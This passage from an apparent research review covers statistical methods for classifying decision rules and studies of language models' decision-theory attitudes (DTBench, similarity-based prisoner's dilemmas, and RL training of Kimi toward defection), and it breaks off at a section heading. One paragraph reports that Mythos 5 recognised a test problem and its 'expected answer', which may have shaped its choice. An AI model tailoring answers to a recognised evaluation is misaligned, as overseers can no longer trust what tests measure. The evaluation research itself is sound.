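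One different answer could change both figures substantially. If one of the three diagnostic answers that matched A had matched the other rule instead, the model would have matched each rule 17 times and the ratio would be exactly 1, with shared or separate error rates. The shared-rate figure also depends heavily on the assumed error rate, falling from 361 at 0.05 to 16 at 0.2.

### Errors that shrink as the stakes grow

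A constant error rate implies that a model is as likely to slip when one option is worth slightly more than the other as when it is worth a thousand times more. Logit errors drop that assumption. If the rule values the options at $U_1$ and $U_2$, the model chooses the first with probability

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda (U_1-U_2)}}$$

where $e$ in this formula is the base of natural logarithms and $\lambda$ measures how sharply choices respond to the difference. (A rule with logit errors is a random utility model, and estimating one means recovering the utilities as well as the errors.)

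The same answer can be strong evidence against a decision rule if the error rate is constant but weak evidence if errors are logit. Suppose an EDT agent errs 10 per cent of the time in the version of Newcomb's problem with 2,000 dollars in the opaque box and a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time. Taking one box there has an expected value 600 dollars higher than taking two. In the version with 1,001 dollars and 99 per cent accuracy, taking two boxes is better by only 19 dollars. With a constant error rate, the agent takes one box in this second version 10 per cent of the time. With logit errors and the same $\lambda$, it takes one box 48 per cent of the time, so that wrong answer is hardly evidence against EDT. A CDT agent with the same $\lambda$ would still take two boxes about 97 per cent of the time, because for CDT the gap is always 1,000 dollars.

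Logit errors are often more realistic, but they only work with rules that assign a value to each option. "Always take the first option listed" doesn't do this, and neither do many moral principles.

### Estimating the rules and sorting the people

So far we have considered two rules and one decision maker. In *Are People Bayesian?*, El-Gamal and Grether (1995) developed a procedure for classifying many decision makers when nobody knows which rules the group uses, or how many. They applied it to 257 students at four Californian colleges and universities, who made between 14 and 21 choices each.

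The experimenters had two bingo cages. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. They announced the prior probability that they would use cage A (one third, one half or two thirds), selected a cage out of sight, drew six balls from it with replacement and read out the results. Each student then named the cage that seemed more likely.

With three priors and seven possible numbers of N's there are 21 situations, and more than two million ways of assigning an answer to each. El-Gamal and Grether considered only rules with a cutoff for each prior, under which a student picks cage A if the number of N's exceeds the cutoff. That leaves 512 rules. Three of them turned out to matter:

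| Rule | Cutoff at prior 1/3 | Cutoff at prior 1/2 | Cutoff at prior 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Representativeness (ignores the prior) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Conservatism (gives the prior too much weight) | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The estimation-classification algorithm then works as follows.

1. Fix the number of rules $k$, starting with one.
2. Take a set of $k$ rules. For each person, count the departures from each rule in the set, and assign the person to the rule with the fewest.
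3. Divide all the departures by all the choices to get the error rate, and calculate the likelihood of the data.
4. Do this for every set of $k$ rules and keep the set with the highest likelihood.
5. Raise $k$ by one and repeat, until the gain in fit no longer covers a penalty for the extra rule.

The algorithm takes each person's choices and a class of possible rules. It returns the number of rules, the rules themselves, the rule assigned to each person and one error rate. It assumes that each person follows a single rule throughout and that the error rate is the same for all people and situations. El-Gamal and Grether define their error rate as the chance of a random guess. Half of all guesses agree with the rule by luck, so the error rates given here are half of theirs.

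When the algorithm was allowed one rule for the pooled data, it selected Bayes's rule, and 19 per cent of choices departed from that rule. When it was allowed two, it assigned 162 students to Bayes's rule and 95 to representativeness, and 15 per cent of choices departed from the assigned rule. When it was allowed three, it assigned 120 students to Bayes's rule, 93 to representativeness and 44 to conservatism.

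More rules always fit at least as well, so the penalty determines where the search stops. For $n$ people, El-Gamal and Grether maximise

$$\log L - 3k\log 8 - k\log 2 - n\log k$$

The penalty comes from prior probabilities that halve with each additional rule and treat all sets of $k$ rules, and all assignments of people to them, as equally likely. Adding representativeness raised the log-likelihood by about 281 and the penalty by 185. Adding conservatism raised the log-likelihood by 98 but the penalty by 111, so the pooled analysis stops at two rules. Akaike's criterion, a common alternative, deducts one for each fitted parameter. If only the three cutoffs count as parameters, conservatism would have easily qualified under this criterion, and so would a fourth rule. The conclusion about whether any students were conservatives therefore depends partly on which formula the researcher chooses.

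The counts of choices in each situation also make it possible to check the error assumption. For every situation, one can calculate the odds in favour of the likelier cage and see how often the students chose the other one:

| Rules that disagree with Bayes's rule | Odds for the likelier cage | Choices | Share against Bayes's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 to 1 or more | 767 | 7% |
| None | about 2.8 to 1 | 1,718 | 11% |
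| None | about 1.4 to 1 | 531 | 19% |
| Conservatism | about 1.4 to 1 | 479 | 23% |
| Representativeness | about 1.4 to 1 | 1,025 | 40% |

Where all three rules agree, departures from them rise from 7 to 19 per cent as the odds approach even, so the error rate is not constant. But logit errors around Bayes's rule cannot explain the whole pattern either. The last three rows have the same odds, so such errors should be equally common in each. Yet students went against Bayes's rule twice as often where following representativeness meant doing so. Some other rule, or some tendency to neglect the prior, must also have influenced their choices.

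### Finite mixtures

Assigning each person to the best-fitting rule makes people look more consistent than they are. A Bayesian student who makes mistakes on a few crucial items is classified as following some other rule, and those mistakes no longer count as errors. El-Gamal and Grether acknowledge that their error rate is biased downwards for this reason.

A finite mixture model avoids firm assignments. It assumes that a share $\pi_j$ of the population follows rule $j$, so the likelihood of person $i$'s answers $x_i$ is an average over the rules:

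$$P(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, L_j(x_i)$$

Researchers usually fit the shares and the error rate by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step takes the current estimates and uses Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability that each person follows each rule:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j L_j(x_i)}{\sum_h \pi_h L_h(x_i)}$$

The maximisation step sets each rule's share to the average probability, across people, of following that rule. It also sets the error rate to the average fraction of choices that depart from a rule, weighting each person's departures by the probability that they follow that rule. The steps repeat until the estimates settle. The result is a share for each rule, an error rate and, for each person, a probability of following each rule instead of a single label.

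The share of decision makers who follow each rule affects how an individual record should be classified. In the example with 20 items and a shared error rate, the likelihood ratio was 81 in favor of A. If the two rules are equally common, the probability that the decision maker follows A is 0.99. If only one in ten decision makers follows A, the probability is 0.9.

El-Gamal and Grether refitted their data with a mixture model, keeping the same rules. With two rules, the model estimated that 66 per cent of subjects used Bayes's rule and 34 per cent used representativeness, compared with 63 and 37 per cent when each subject was assigned to a single rule. With three rules, the share using conservatism was 12 per cent under the mixture model and 17 per cent by assignment. They concluded that assignment, the simpler method, was reliable for these data. That is fair for the choice of rules, but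 a drop of nearly a third is large for estimating how common conservatism is.

The same method works for rules that respond to another player's moves, where economists call it strategy frequency estimation. Researchers also don't have to list the candidate rules in advance. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, devised a Bayesian procedure that infers the nature and number of the rules from the data. Their subjects fell into three types, which the researchers then gave names such as "Near Rational". Inferring the rules from the data lowers the risk of leaving out the true one, but naming an estimated pattern is an interpretation, and another rule might fit the pattern equally well.

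### Classifying one decision maker at a time

Psychologists often want to know how a particular individual makes decisions. In a typical task, the person uses several cues, some more reliable than others, to judge which of two options is better. Under the "take-the-best" rule, they follow the most reliable cue on which the options differ. Under "equal weights", they choose the option favoured by more cues and guess if there is a tie. Suppose the most reliable cue favours A. If three weaker cues favour B, take-the-best selects A and equal weights selects B. If only one weaker cue favours B, take-the-best still selects A, but equal weights leads to a guess.

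Bröder and Schiffer (2003) proposed a method of classifying people from choices that contain errors. According to Glöckner's *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (2009), the method compares how probable a person's choices are under each strategy, given a constant error rate. It uses the number of times the person chose each option on each type of item to find the strategy under which those counts are most likely. It requires no assumption about how common the strategies are in the population, so it also suits the classification of a single language model. But it cannot distinguish strategies that predict the same choices, so Glöckner's own method adds other measures.

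The method originally handled only strategies that make a definite prediction. Hilbig and Moshagen's *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification* (2014) extended it to models that predict probabilities, such as those in which a person accumulates evidence until one option is far enough ahead. Under these models, the expected rate of "wrong" choices can differ between types of items.

Guessing needs to be treated separately from error. Hilbig and Moshagen's *Erratum to Generalized outcome-based strategy classification* gives corrected equations in which take-the-best has one error rate for all types of item, while equal weights has a probability fixed at one half on the type where it leads to a guess. Suppose there are ten such items, take-the-best predicts A on all of them, and the person chooses A on eight. The likelihood of these answers is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, under equal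 weights and about 0.0067 under take-the-best with an error rate of 0.2, so they favour take-the-best by about seven to one. If the researcher had assumed that equal weights makes no prediction on these items, the answers could not have helped to distinguish the two rules. A rule that sometimes selects no option is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies what a decision maker following it does in those cases.

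### When none of the candidates fits

In *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, Moshagen, Hilbig and Glöckner (2011) point out that researchers can miss that all their candidate models are wrong because they don't consider systematic error and neglect how well the winning model fits overall.

Systematic error is easy to miss because the constant-error likelihood depends only on the total number of departures from the rule. Suppose a rule makes predictions for 40 items, ten of each of four types, and a model departs from it eight times. The likelihood is the same whether the model departs twice on each type or eight times on one type and never on the others. Two departures on each type look like random error at a rate of 20 per cent. But at that rate, the chance of eight or more departures on a given type is below one in 10,000, so if all eight fall on one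 type, the model is almost certainly doing something else on those items.

To check whether the winning rule fits well enough, the researcher can compare it with a statistical model that has a free choice probability for every type of item. If the free model fits far better than chance would allow, the researcher should conclude that none of the candidate rules describes the choices. El-Gamal and Grether tested their rules against a weaker alternative, in which everyone always names the same cage apart from errors. Their rules fit clearly better, which shows that the students responded to the evidence but not that the rules correctly describe how they used it.

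A researcher can also add a type that answers every item at random. This keeps people who weren't paying attention from inflating the error rate of everyone else, but it does not identify a consistent decision maker whose rule isn't listed. Adding hundreds of specific rules makes a good fit less informative, because a set containing every possible pattern of answers would fit any record perfectly without showing which rule produced it. A larger set therefore needs a heavier penalty or more diagnostic items.

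### Testing the method on simulated decision makers

A researcher can test a classifier on simulated answers before applying it to real ones. She simulates decision makers who follow a known rule with a known error rate, then records how often the classifier identifies that rule from their answers.

Dvorak (2023), who introduces *stratEst*, a software package for estimating strategy frequencies, recommends this step because the parameters of a mixture may not be identified. His example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a mixture of players who always cooperate and players who cooperate until someone defects and then always defect. If neither type ever makes an error, nobody defects, and the share of each type can't be estimated from the data. Occasional errors would help, because the two types respond differently once someone defects.

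A table of confusions shows which mistakes to expect. Its rows are the true rules and its columns the rules that the classifier returns. The students in El-Gamal and Grether's experiment met, on average, about four situations in which representativeness disagreed with Bayes's rule, and about two in which conservatism did. For a person with exactly those numbers of diagnostic items and an error rate of 15 per cent, assignment to the best-fitting rule with ties split evenly would give:

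| True rule | Classified as Bayes | Classified as representativeness | Classified as conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Representativeness | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Conservatism | 14% | 2% | 84% |

In a population made up entirely of Bayesians, 14 per cent would appear to be conservatives. In El-Gamal and Grether's simulations, which handled ties in several ways, around 15 per cent of Bayesians were misclassified when the records were about as long as theirs. Researchers can use such a table to correct the shares assigned to each rule. The algorithm assigned shares of 47, 36 and 17 per cent to the three rules. Correcting for misclassification changes these to about 54, 36 and 10 per cent, close to the mixture model's 54, 34 and 12 per cent.

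More data per decision maker reduces the chance of mistaking one rule for another. In *Uncovering Behavioral Strategies*, El-Gamal and Grether proved that their estimates approach the truth as the number of people and the number of tasks per person both grow, provided the true rules are among the candidate rules.

In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used known strategies to generate rock-paper-scissors games of 100 to 1,000 rounds, then tested whether the strategies could be identified from the records. A maximum-likelihood classifier identified them correctly every time. It had a complete list of the strategies to choose from, so its perfect score shows only that the records contained enough evidence to tell them apart. Language models given the same task did worse, and longer records did not help. A researcher with a list of candidate rules should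 therefore calculate their likelihoods instead of asking another model to judge which rule the choices follow.

Simulated decision makers make whatever errors the researcher programmed. A harder test would use language models trained to follow a known rule, since they would make the errors that real models make.

### What changes for a language model

Researchers have since given tasks like El-Gamal and Grether's to ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 did worse than the human subjects, while the later GPT-4o gave nearly perfect Bayesian classifications. Answers that good rule out representativeness and any conservatism strong enough to move a cutoff, but they don't show that the model gives the prior its proper weight.

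Suppose a decision maker multiplies the logarithm of the prior odds by a weight $w$, adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the six draws, and picks cage A if the total is positive. Under Bayes's rule $w$ is 1, and under representativeness it is 0. In El-Gamal and Grether's design, every $w$ between about 0.51 and 1.49 produces the Bayesian choice in all 21 situations, so a model that underweights the prior by 40 per cent would still match Bayes's rule in every situation. El-Gamal and Grether point out that a mildly conservative student could also look Bayesian. Errors would help distinguish these weights if they followed the logit pattern, because their frequency in each situation would show how strongly the model favours each cage, but a model that never errs doesn't provide this information.

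Additional items can narrow the range. With a prior of one quarter for cage A and five N's, the odds for A are about 0.94 to 1, so Bayes's rule gives B, while a decision maker with a weight below 0.94 selects A. But a Bayesian whose errors depend on the stakes would choose almost at random on this item. Items that separate similar rules often have the noisiest answers.

Errors are less of an obstacle to classifying a language model than to classifying a person, because a researcher can sample the model's answer to the same item hundreds of times. She can estimate the choice probability for each item separately, without assuming that the error rate is constant or follows a logit curve, and then check which assumption holds.

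Treating repeated samples of the same item as if each were a new item can greatly overstate the evidence for a rule. Suppose a model gets four diagnostic items 50 times each, and always gives rule A's answer on three of them and rule B's on the fourth. If these are counted as 200 independent answers with an error rate of 0.1, they favour A by $9^{100}$ to 1. But 50 identical answers to one item may all have the same cause, such as an unusual phrase in the prompt or a similar puzzle in the training data. If departures from a rule depend on the item rather than the sample, three items favour A and one favours B, so the ratio is only 81 to 1. At a temperature of zero, a model that departs from its rule on an item may do so every time, and the departure isn't random error.

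Rewording an item helps to remove the effect of a single phrase, but the versions still share the numbers, the story and any resemblance to a famous problem. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent items that $r$ related ones are worth:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{r}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between departures on two versions of the same item. With a correlation of 0.8, ten versions provide about as much information as 1.2 independent items, and a hundred provide no more than 1.25 would. New stories and payoffs add more information than further paraphrases.

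Standard errors should reflect this dependence. For human data, Dvorak recommends a block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws participants at random, keeping each participant's choices together, and re-estimates the model each time. For a single language model, the natural block is an item with all its rewordings and repeated samples. If the result changes from one draw to the next, it depends on which problems the researcher happened to write.

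Mixture shares also mean something different for a language model that answers each item in a new conversation. In El-Gamal and Grether's data, each person uses the same rule from one choice to the next, which allows the analysis to separate types. The model's answers are not linked in this way. If it gives rule A's answer 60 per cent of the time on each of two diagnostic items, it might follow rule A in 60 per cent of conversations and rule B in the rest, or it might choose between the two answers afresh on every item. With one item per conversation, the data cannot distinguish these possibilities, because both produce the same distribution of answers.

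Asking both items in one conversation distinguishes a model that adopts one rule for the whole conversation from one that chooses afresh for each item. If neither makes errors, the first gives A's answer to both items 60 per cent of the time and B's to both 40 per cent of the time, while the second gives one of each 48 per cent of the time. However, a model that can see its first answer may repeat the pattern for consistency, which looks the same as adopting a rule. To check for this, the researcher can insert a randomly chosen first answer into the conversation. If the model's second answer follows the inserted one, consistency with the visible text is enough to explain the link.

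If 60 per cent of the students in a study follow a rule, that share is an estimate for other students from the same colleges. When 60 per cent of a model's samples follow the rule, we can estimate how often that model would follow it again with the same prompts and settings, but not how other models would behave. Pooling a dozen models as if they were a dozen people doesn't solve this, because models from the same developer, or with similar training data, are likely to depart from a rule on the same items.

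## What tests show about the decision theory of language models

DTBench, built by a team at the research organisation Redwood Research, is the main test of language models' decision theory. It has 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's and the twin prisoner's dilemma. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. A typical one asks what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. The other 130 test attitude by asking what the model itself would do or which view it agrees with. Each answer to these is scored as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

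The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert, Emery Cooper, checked them. Random guessing would score 40 per cent on the capability questions, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of them correctly. When a model that scores this high gives the CDT answer to an attitude question, it probably understands what EDT recommends.

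### Stronger models lean further from CDT

In August 2026 the benchmark's developers published correlations between models' capability scores and their preference against CDT answers. The correlation was 0.8 across all the models, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. It was still 0.78 without Anthropic's models, so the overall trend doesn't depend on them.

The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence about capability than it looks, because attitude correlates just as strongly with release date among Anthropic's flagship models. Anything Anthropic changed steadily from one release to the next, such as its training data, would produce the same pattern.

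Anthropic found the same link between capability and attitude when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, also compares individual models at different effort settings, which control how much computation a model spends on an answer. Higher effort raised both the capability score and agreement with EDT. A model's weights are the same at every effort setting, so differences in training can't explain this part of the trend, although longer reasoning may draw more heavily on what the model learned in training. The benchmark's developers made a similar comparison for the most recent models but found the results too noisy to interpret, because extra effort barely improves those models' capability scores.

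### Explanations for the trend

All models may lean equally towards EDT, with the stronger ones better at acting on it. Suppose every model prefers the EDT answer in 70 per cent of the scenarios it understands and picks one of two answers at random in the rest. A model that understands 40 per cent of the scenarios will agree with EDT 58 per cent of the time, and one that understands nearly all of them will agree about 70 per cent of the time.

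The developers tested this explanation with a logistic regression. They grouped capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, then checked whether a model's overall capability still predicted its attitude in a scenario after controlling for its capability score on that scenario. If stronger models were only better at carrying out a fixed leaning, overall capability should no longer predict attitude. It still did, which counts against the explanation.

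But the regression can't rule out the fixed-leaning explanation, because the benchmark has only about three capability questions for each attitude question, too few to measure well whether a model understood a scenario. Two models might both correctly answer a scenario's only capability question, though one scores 98 per cent overall and the other 60. If wrong answers come only from failed guesses, and guesses succeed 40 per cent of the time, the first model understood the scenario with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.56. If both choose EDT's answer 70 per cent of the time when they understand a scenario, the first will choose it here 70 per cent of the time and the second 61 per cent. Overall capability would then predict attitude even though the fixed-leaning explanation was true.

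Training text is another possible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. One forum commenter suggested that Anthropic trains more heavily on LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour one-boxing. Another suggested that other companies' models pick up the same views from training on Claude's outputs. Neither commenter offered data on what any company trains on.

There is some indirect evidence that models may have acquired a preference for one-boxing along with other philosophical opinions, instead of working it out from decision problems. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave several models a survey that professional philosophers had answered in 2020. The models often agreed with each other where philosophers disagree, and their answers tended towards what Freeborn calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective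 altruist" clusters of belief. He suggests training data and system prompts as possible causes. A preference for one-boxing would fit the first cluster well. Acquiring it with that cluster would explain why models share the preference, but it would explain the trend only if stronger models absorbed more of the cluster or recent training data contained more of it.

Models might also defer to the people they consider experts, and deferring to academic experts should push them towards CDT. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* found that 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists who answered chose two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21 per cent chose one. Among philosophers in general, 39 per cent chose two boxes and 31 per cent chose one. A forum commenter who had tested models on philosophical questions reported that Fable 5 took two boxes under the default wording, but one box when the prompt told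 it to ignore what philosophers think. If that result holds up, this model leans away from CDT but defers to philosophers by default. However, the instruction is also a hint, because a person who tells a model to ignore the majority may seem to want the minority's answer.

The trend could still come from models deferring to someone else. One commenter in the same discussion suggested that Claude gives the answer it predicts Anthropic would want. Another, writing about the Kimi experiment described below, suggested that models name FDT because people who bring up such a niche theory usually like it. Both are conjectures from forum comments, and the test with the philosophers doesn't address either. A direct test would attribute the question to different people, such as an academic causal decision theorist or a LessWrong user, and check whether the answers shift toward each person's likely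 view.

### What an "EDT" score measures

DTBench was built to compare EDT with CDT. EDT and FDT agree on most of its attitude questions, so a model that always followed FDT would get a high EDT score. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's blog review of Anthropic's results, suggests that the trend is really towards some other pattern of decisions, which a dataset designed for EDT and CDT captures badly. It also notes that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT.

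Opus 4.7's departures from EDT give only limited support to the view that it follows FDT. In a forum comment, Cooper sorted 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. If the model were following FDT without error, the two theories would differ on all 17. By Cooper's judgement, they give the same answer on 13, so on those the model did not fully agree with FDT either. They differ on two because FDT, unlike ordinary EDT, evaluates a policy without first conditioning on what the agent has observed. They differ on another only because the question mentions EDT by name, and the last is unclear.

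The count leaves out another 16 questions that Cooper considers confounded, meaning that a model can give the "CDT" answer for reasons unrelated to CDT. In one, an AI assistant checking a machine-learning program for its user, Alice, notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which is scored as agreement with CDT. But an assistant that rejected CDT could give the same answer if it thought the matter was too minor to mention or that Alice was entitled to build the agent she wanted. Other confounded questions are about whether an argument for one theory is good, and a person can accept a particular argument for CDT but still reject the theory.

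These 16 questions make up about 12 per cent of the attitude section and nearly half of the 33 on which Opus 4.7 fell short of full agreement with EDT. They can make a model look closer to CDT than it is. They would distort the comparison between models only if stronger and weaker models answered them differently. This is possible because questions about arguments and duties require other abilities. Reporting the attitude score with and without these questions would show how much they affect it.

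Anthropic looked for FDT more directly, in the reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote before answering. At maximum effort, the model mentioned FDT in most of its transcripts. In 102 of them it worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded about the theories | Transcripts | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| FDT and EDT agree, against CDT | 90 | the FDT and EDT answer in all 90 |
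| FDT and CDT agree, against EDT | 12 | the FDT and CDT answer in 10 |

Of the three theories, only FDT fits both rows well. CDT fits none of the 90 transcripts in the first row, and EDT fits only two of the 12 in the second. Anthropic therefore suggests that a trend towards FDT may describe its models better than a trend towards EDT.

Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions, so the table's sorting relies on the model's own conclusions. A model that first settled on an answer and then decided that FDT supported it would produce the same table, and a larger sample would not fix this. Another problem is that the model can recognize the questions. In the transcript that Anthropic prints, Mythos 5 refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, the answer that separates FDT from EDT. But it also identifies the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalls that they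 argue for refusing, and notes what the "expected answer" is. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have influenced the choice.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. The question did not mention FDT, so the models weren't simply picking up on the user's choice of topic. But each model answered only this one prompt, and a model's choices may not follow the theory it names. If the commenter's result with the default wording is right, Fable 5 sometimes takes two boxes even though the theory it consistently names recommends taking one.

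Adding more problems like XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker to the benchmark would separate FDT from ordinary EDT, but not from an *updateless* version of EDT, which chooses the policy that would have had the highest expected value before the agent observed anything. An updateless EDT agent takes one box, refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver, as an FDT agent does. In a comment on the Kimi study, one of DTBench's developers said they knew of no case in which the two theories clearly recommend different choices. The developers would like to measure updatelessness separately, but regard FDT as too loosely defined to serve as a label.

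### Choices against a similar player

Attitude questions are mostly about what one should do, whereas *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave a similarity score between the model and the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and the researchers collected ten replies at each score. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

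Six of the nine models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, in seven replies out of ten, and never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

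The six models behaved as EDT and FDT predict. A CDT agent could behave the same way only if it cared more about players more like itself, and the models' written reasoning makes that less likely. According to an automated judge that looked for 17 kinds of justification, the models appealed to their own payoff in all scenarios and hardly ever to the welfare of both players. As the score rose, the models argued more often that similar reasoners will choose alike, and in some conditions 96 per cent of replies included this argument.

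The point at which a model switches is harder to use, because "70 per cent similar" leaves open what the other player does in the other 30 per cent of cases. Most often the models assumed that the other player would defect, but in a few replies they assumed that it would make the opposite move to their own. With the payoffs of the Kimi study, an EDT agent would start to cooperate above 50 per cent similarity on the first assumption and above 75 per cent on the second.

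Some models also responded to information that an EDT agent would ignore. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to similarity scores that were random noise. Such a score is no evidence about the other player's move, so an EDT agent that knew the score was random would disregard it. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that the similarity score was unavailable. And some models cooperated much less when Kundu and colleagues described the same relationship in terms of differences. In these models, the word "similarity" itself seems to prompt some of the cooperation that an EDT agent would base on the correlation.

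### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect

All the evidence so far comes from models as their developers released them. The Kimi experiment instead changed a model's behaviour in one kind of problem and measured the effect on its answers in others. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn high grades. They wrote 32 prompts, each a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same text. In one, two market stalls each post a price, and the model chooses whether to keep the standard price or slash it. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the structure.

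At each training step, Kimi produced 16 replies to each prompt. The researchers graded a reply by the average number of points its move would earn against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose $k$ of the 16 replies cooperate. With the basic payoffs, the grades are

$$\text{cooperate: } \frac{(k-1)-(16-k)}{15} = \frac{2k-17}{15} \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } \frac{2k}{15}$$

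A defecting reply scores 17/15 points (about 1.13) more than a cooperating one, whatever $k$ is. Every group that contains both kinds of reply therefore pushes the model towards defection, and a group whose replies all make the same move has no effect. Yet the average grade in the group is $k/16$, so it falls from 1 to 0 as the model goes from always cooperating to always defecting.

Training lowered the average reward, which several readers found perverse. This happens because the algorithm compares replies while holding the rest of the group fixed, much as a CDT agent holds its twin's move fixed. Bell and colleagues' result about learners in predictable environments, described earlier, has the same explanation. The researchers said in the comments that the effect isn't specific to this algorithm. Rewarding each reply with the two players' total would reverse the effect, because with these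 payoffs cooperating always adds one point to the total.

However, both CDT and EDT agents can defect in these prompts. An EDT agent's choice depends on what it believes about its own chance of cooperating. If it thinks this chance is either 0 or 1, it can infer its twin's move from its own, so it cooperates. If it considers every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate of the chance to two thirds and defecting lowers it to one third. Cooperation is then worth one third of a point and defection two thirds, so it defects. Other questions are therefore needed to determine how the training affected Kimi's decision theory.

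The training lasted 70 steps, by which time the model's behaviour had converged. When asked for the correct decision theory in 1,000 samples, the trained Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often as it had before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from fitting only EDT to fitting only CDT, two moved the other way, and one moved from fitting neither to fitting only CDT. The net shift from EDT to CDT was about 32 per cent of the questions that Kimi had originally answered in line with EDT alone. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would be very unlikely, even allowing for some similarity between the questions.

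Kimi's score on the capability questions stayed just under 90 per cent, so its attitude shifted a good deal without a comparable change in its understanding of the theories. Whatever the link between capability and attitude across released models, a good understanding of the theories does not by itself determine a model's attitude.

The Kimi study presents its result as a demonstration that the effect is possible. The researchers chose a very simple environment and a grading scheme that made the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies train models in games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More ordinary training with several agents might push towards CDT too, and there could be far more of it, but the pressure would be weaker and noisier. Deliberate training towards some other decision theory might easily override it. The researchers have no good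 estimate of the effect's size in commercial models.

The trend among released models is the opposite. In a forum comment, one of DTBench's developers says this suggests that companies aren't yet doing much training of the relevant kind. Another commenter says most multi-agent training for language models isn't adversarial, so it may reward cooperation instead.

### A general rule, or an answer that spreads

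Kimi might have learned either to evaluate acts by their causal effects or to defect and give answers that go with defecting. The 24 answers that moved towards CDT offer some evidence for the first possibility. Fourteen were on questions with other players: three prisoner's dilemmas against copies, three stag hunts (in which cooperation pays only if the others cooperate too), and eight other problems with several parties. Seven were on questions about a predictor. Those seven questions have the same structure as the training problems but a different story, with no rival to undercut, so Kimi had learned something broader than how to beat a competing stall.

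The remaining three were abstract, as were both of the answers that moved back towards EDT. On the benchmark, therefore, there was a clear shift in concrete problems and almost no shift in abstract ones. The 3.4-fold rise did come from an abstract question, but only one.

Other questions produced answers that are hard to reconcile with a settled rule:

| Question and answer | Before training | After training |
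|---|---|---|
| "Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma?" Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| "Does LessWrong recommend irrational behavior in the twin prisoner's dilemma?" Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| EDT or CDT, given that LessWrong users favour one-boxing nine to one? CDT | 11.8% | 25.4% |

LessWrong's usual advice is to cooperate with a twin, so a model that had come to see cooperation as irrational should answer yes to the second question as well as the first. Instead, the mention of LessWrong led Kimi to reason that cooperation is rational after all. On the third question, the share of CDT answers doubled but stayed below half. Training had made CDT answers more likely, but how much more depended heavily on the question's wording.

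A forum commenter proposed a simpler explanation for the spread. Text about decision theory associates CDT with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas, so a model that has learned to defect may also become more likely to talk like a defender of CDT. This would explain why the model names CDT as its theory, how it answers the predictor questions and why its answers depend on wording, even if the model hasn't learned a new way of calculating what to do.

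An item on which CDT recommends cooperation would help decide between the two accounts. Suppose the prompt states that the copy will see the model's move and then repeat it. In this case, cooperating causes the copy to cooperate and earns one point, while defecting earns none, so a CDT agent cooperates. A model that had merely learned to defect against copies would still defect. If the trained Kimi cooperated here but defected when the copy moved at the same time, it would be responding to the causal structure of the problem, as CDT requires.

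## Inferring strategies in repeated games

In a prisoner's dilemma that lasts several rounds, players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. A strategy for such a game has to specify a move after every possible history, but a single game reaches only some of those histories. Two strategies can therefore make the same moves throughout a game and still differ in what they would do after histories that never occurred.

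Experimenters usually end the game after each round with a fixed probability, so that players can't tell which round is the last. If the game continues with probability $\delta$, it lasts $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds on average, or five rounds when $\delta$ is 0.8.

### Strategies as automata

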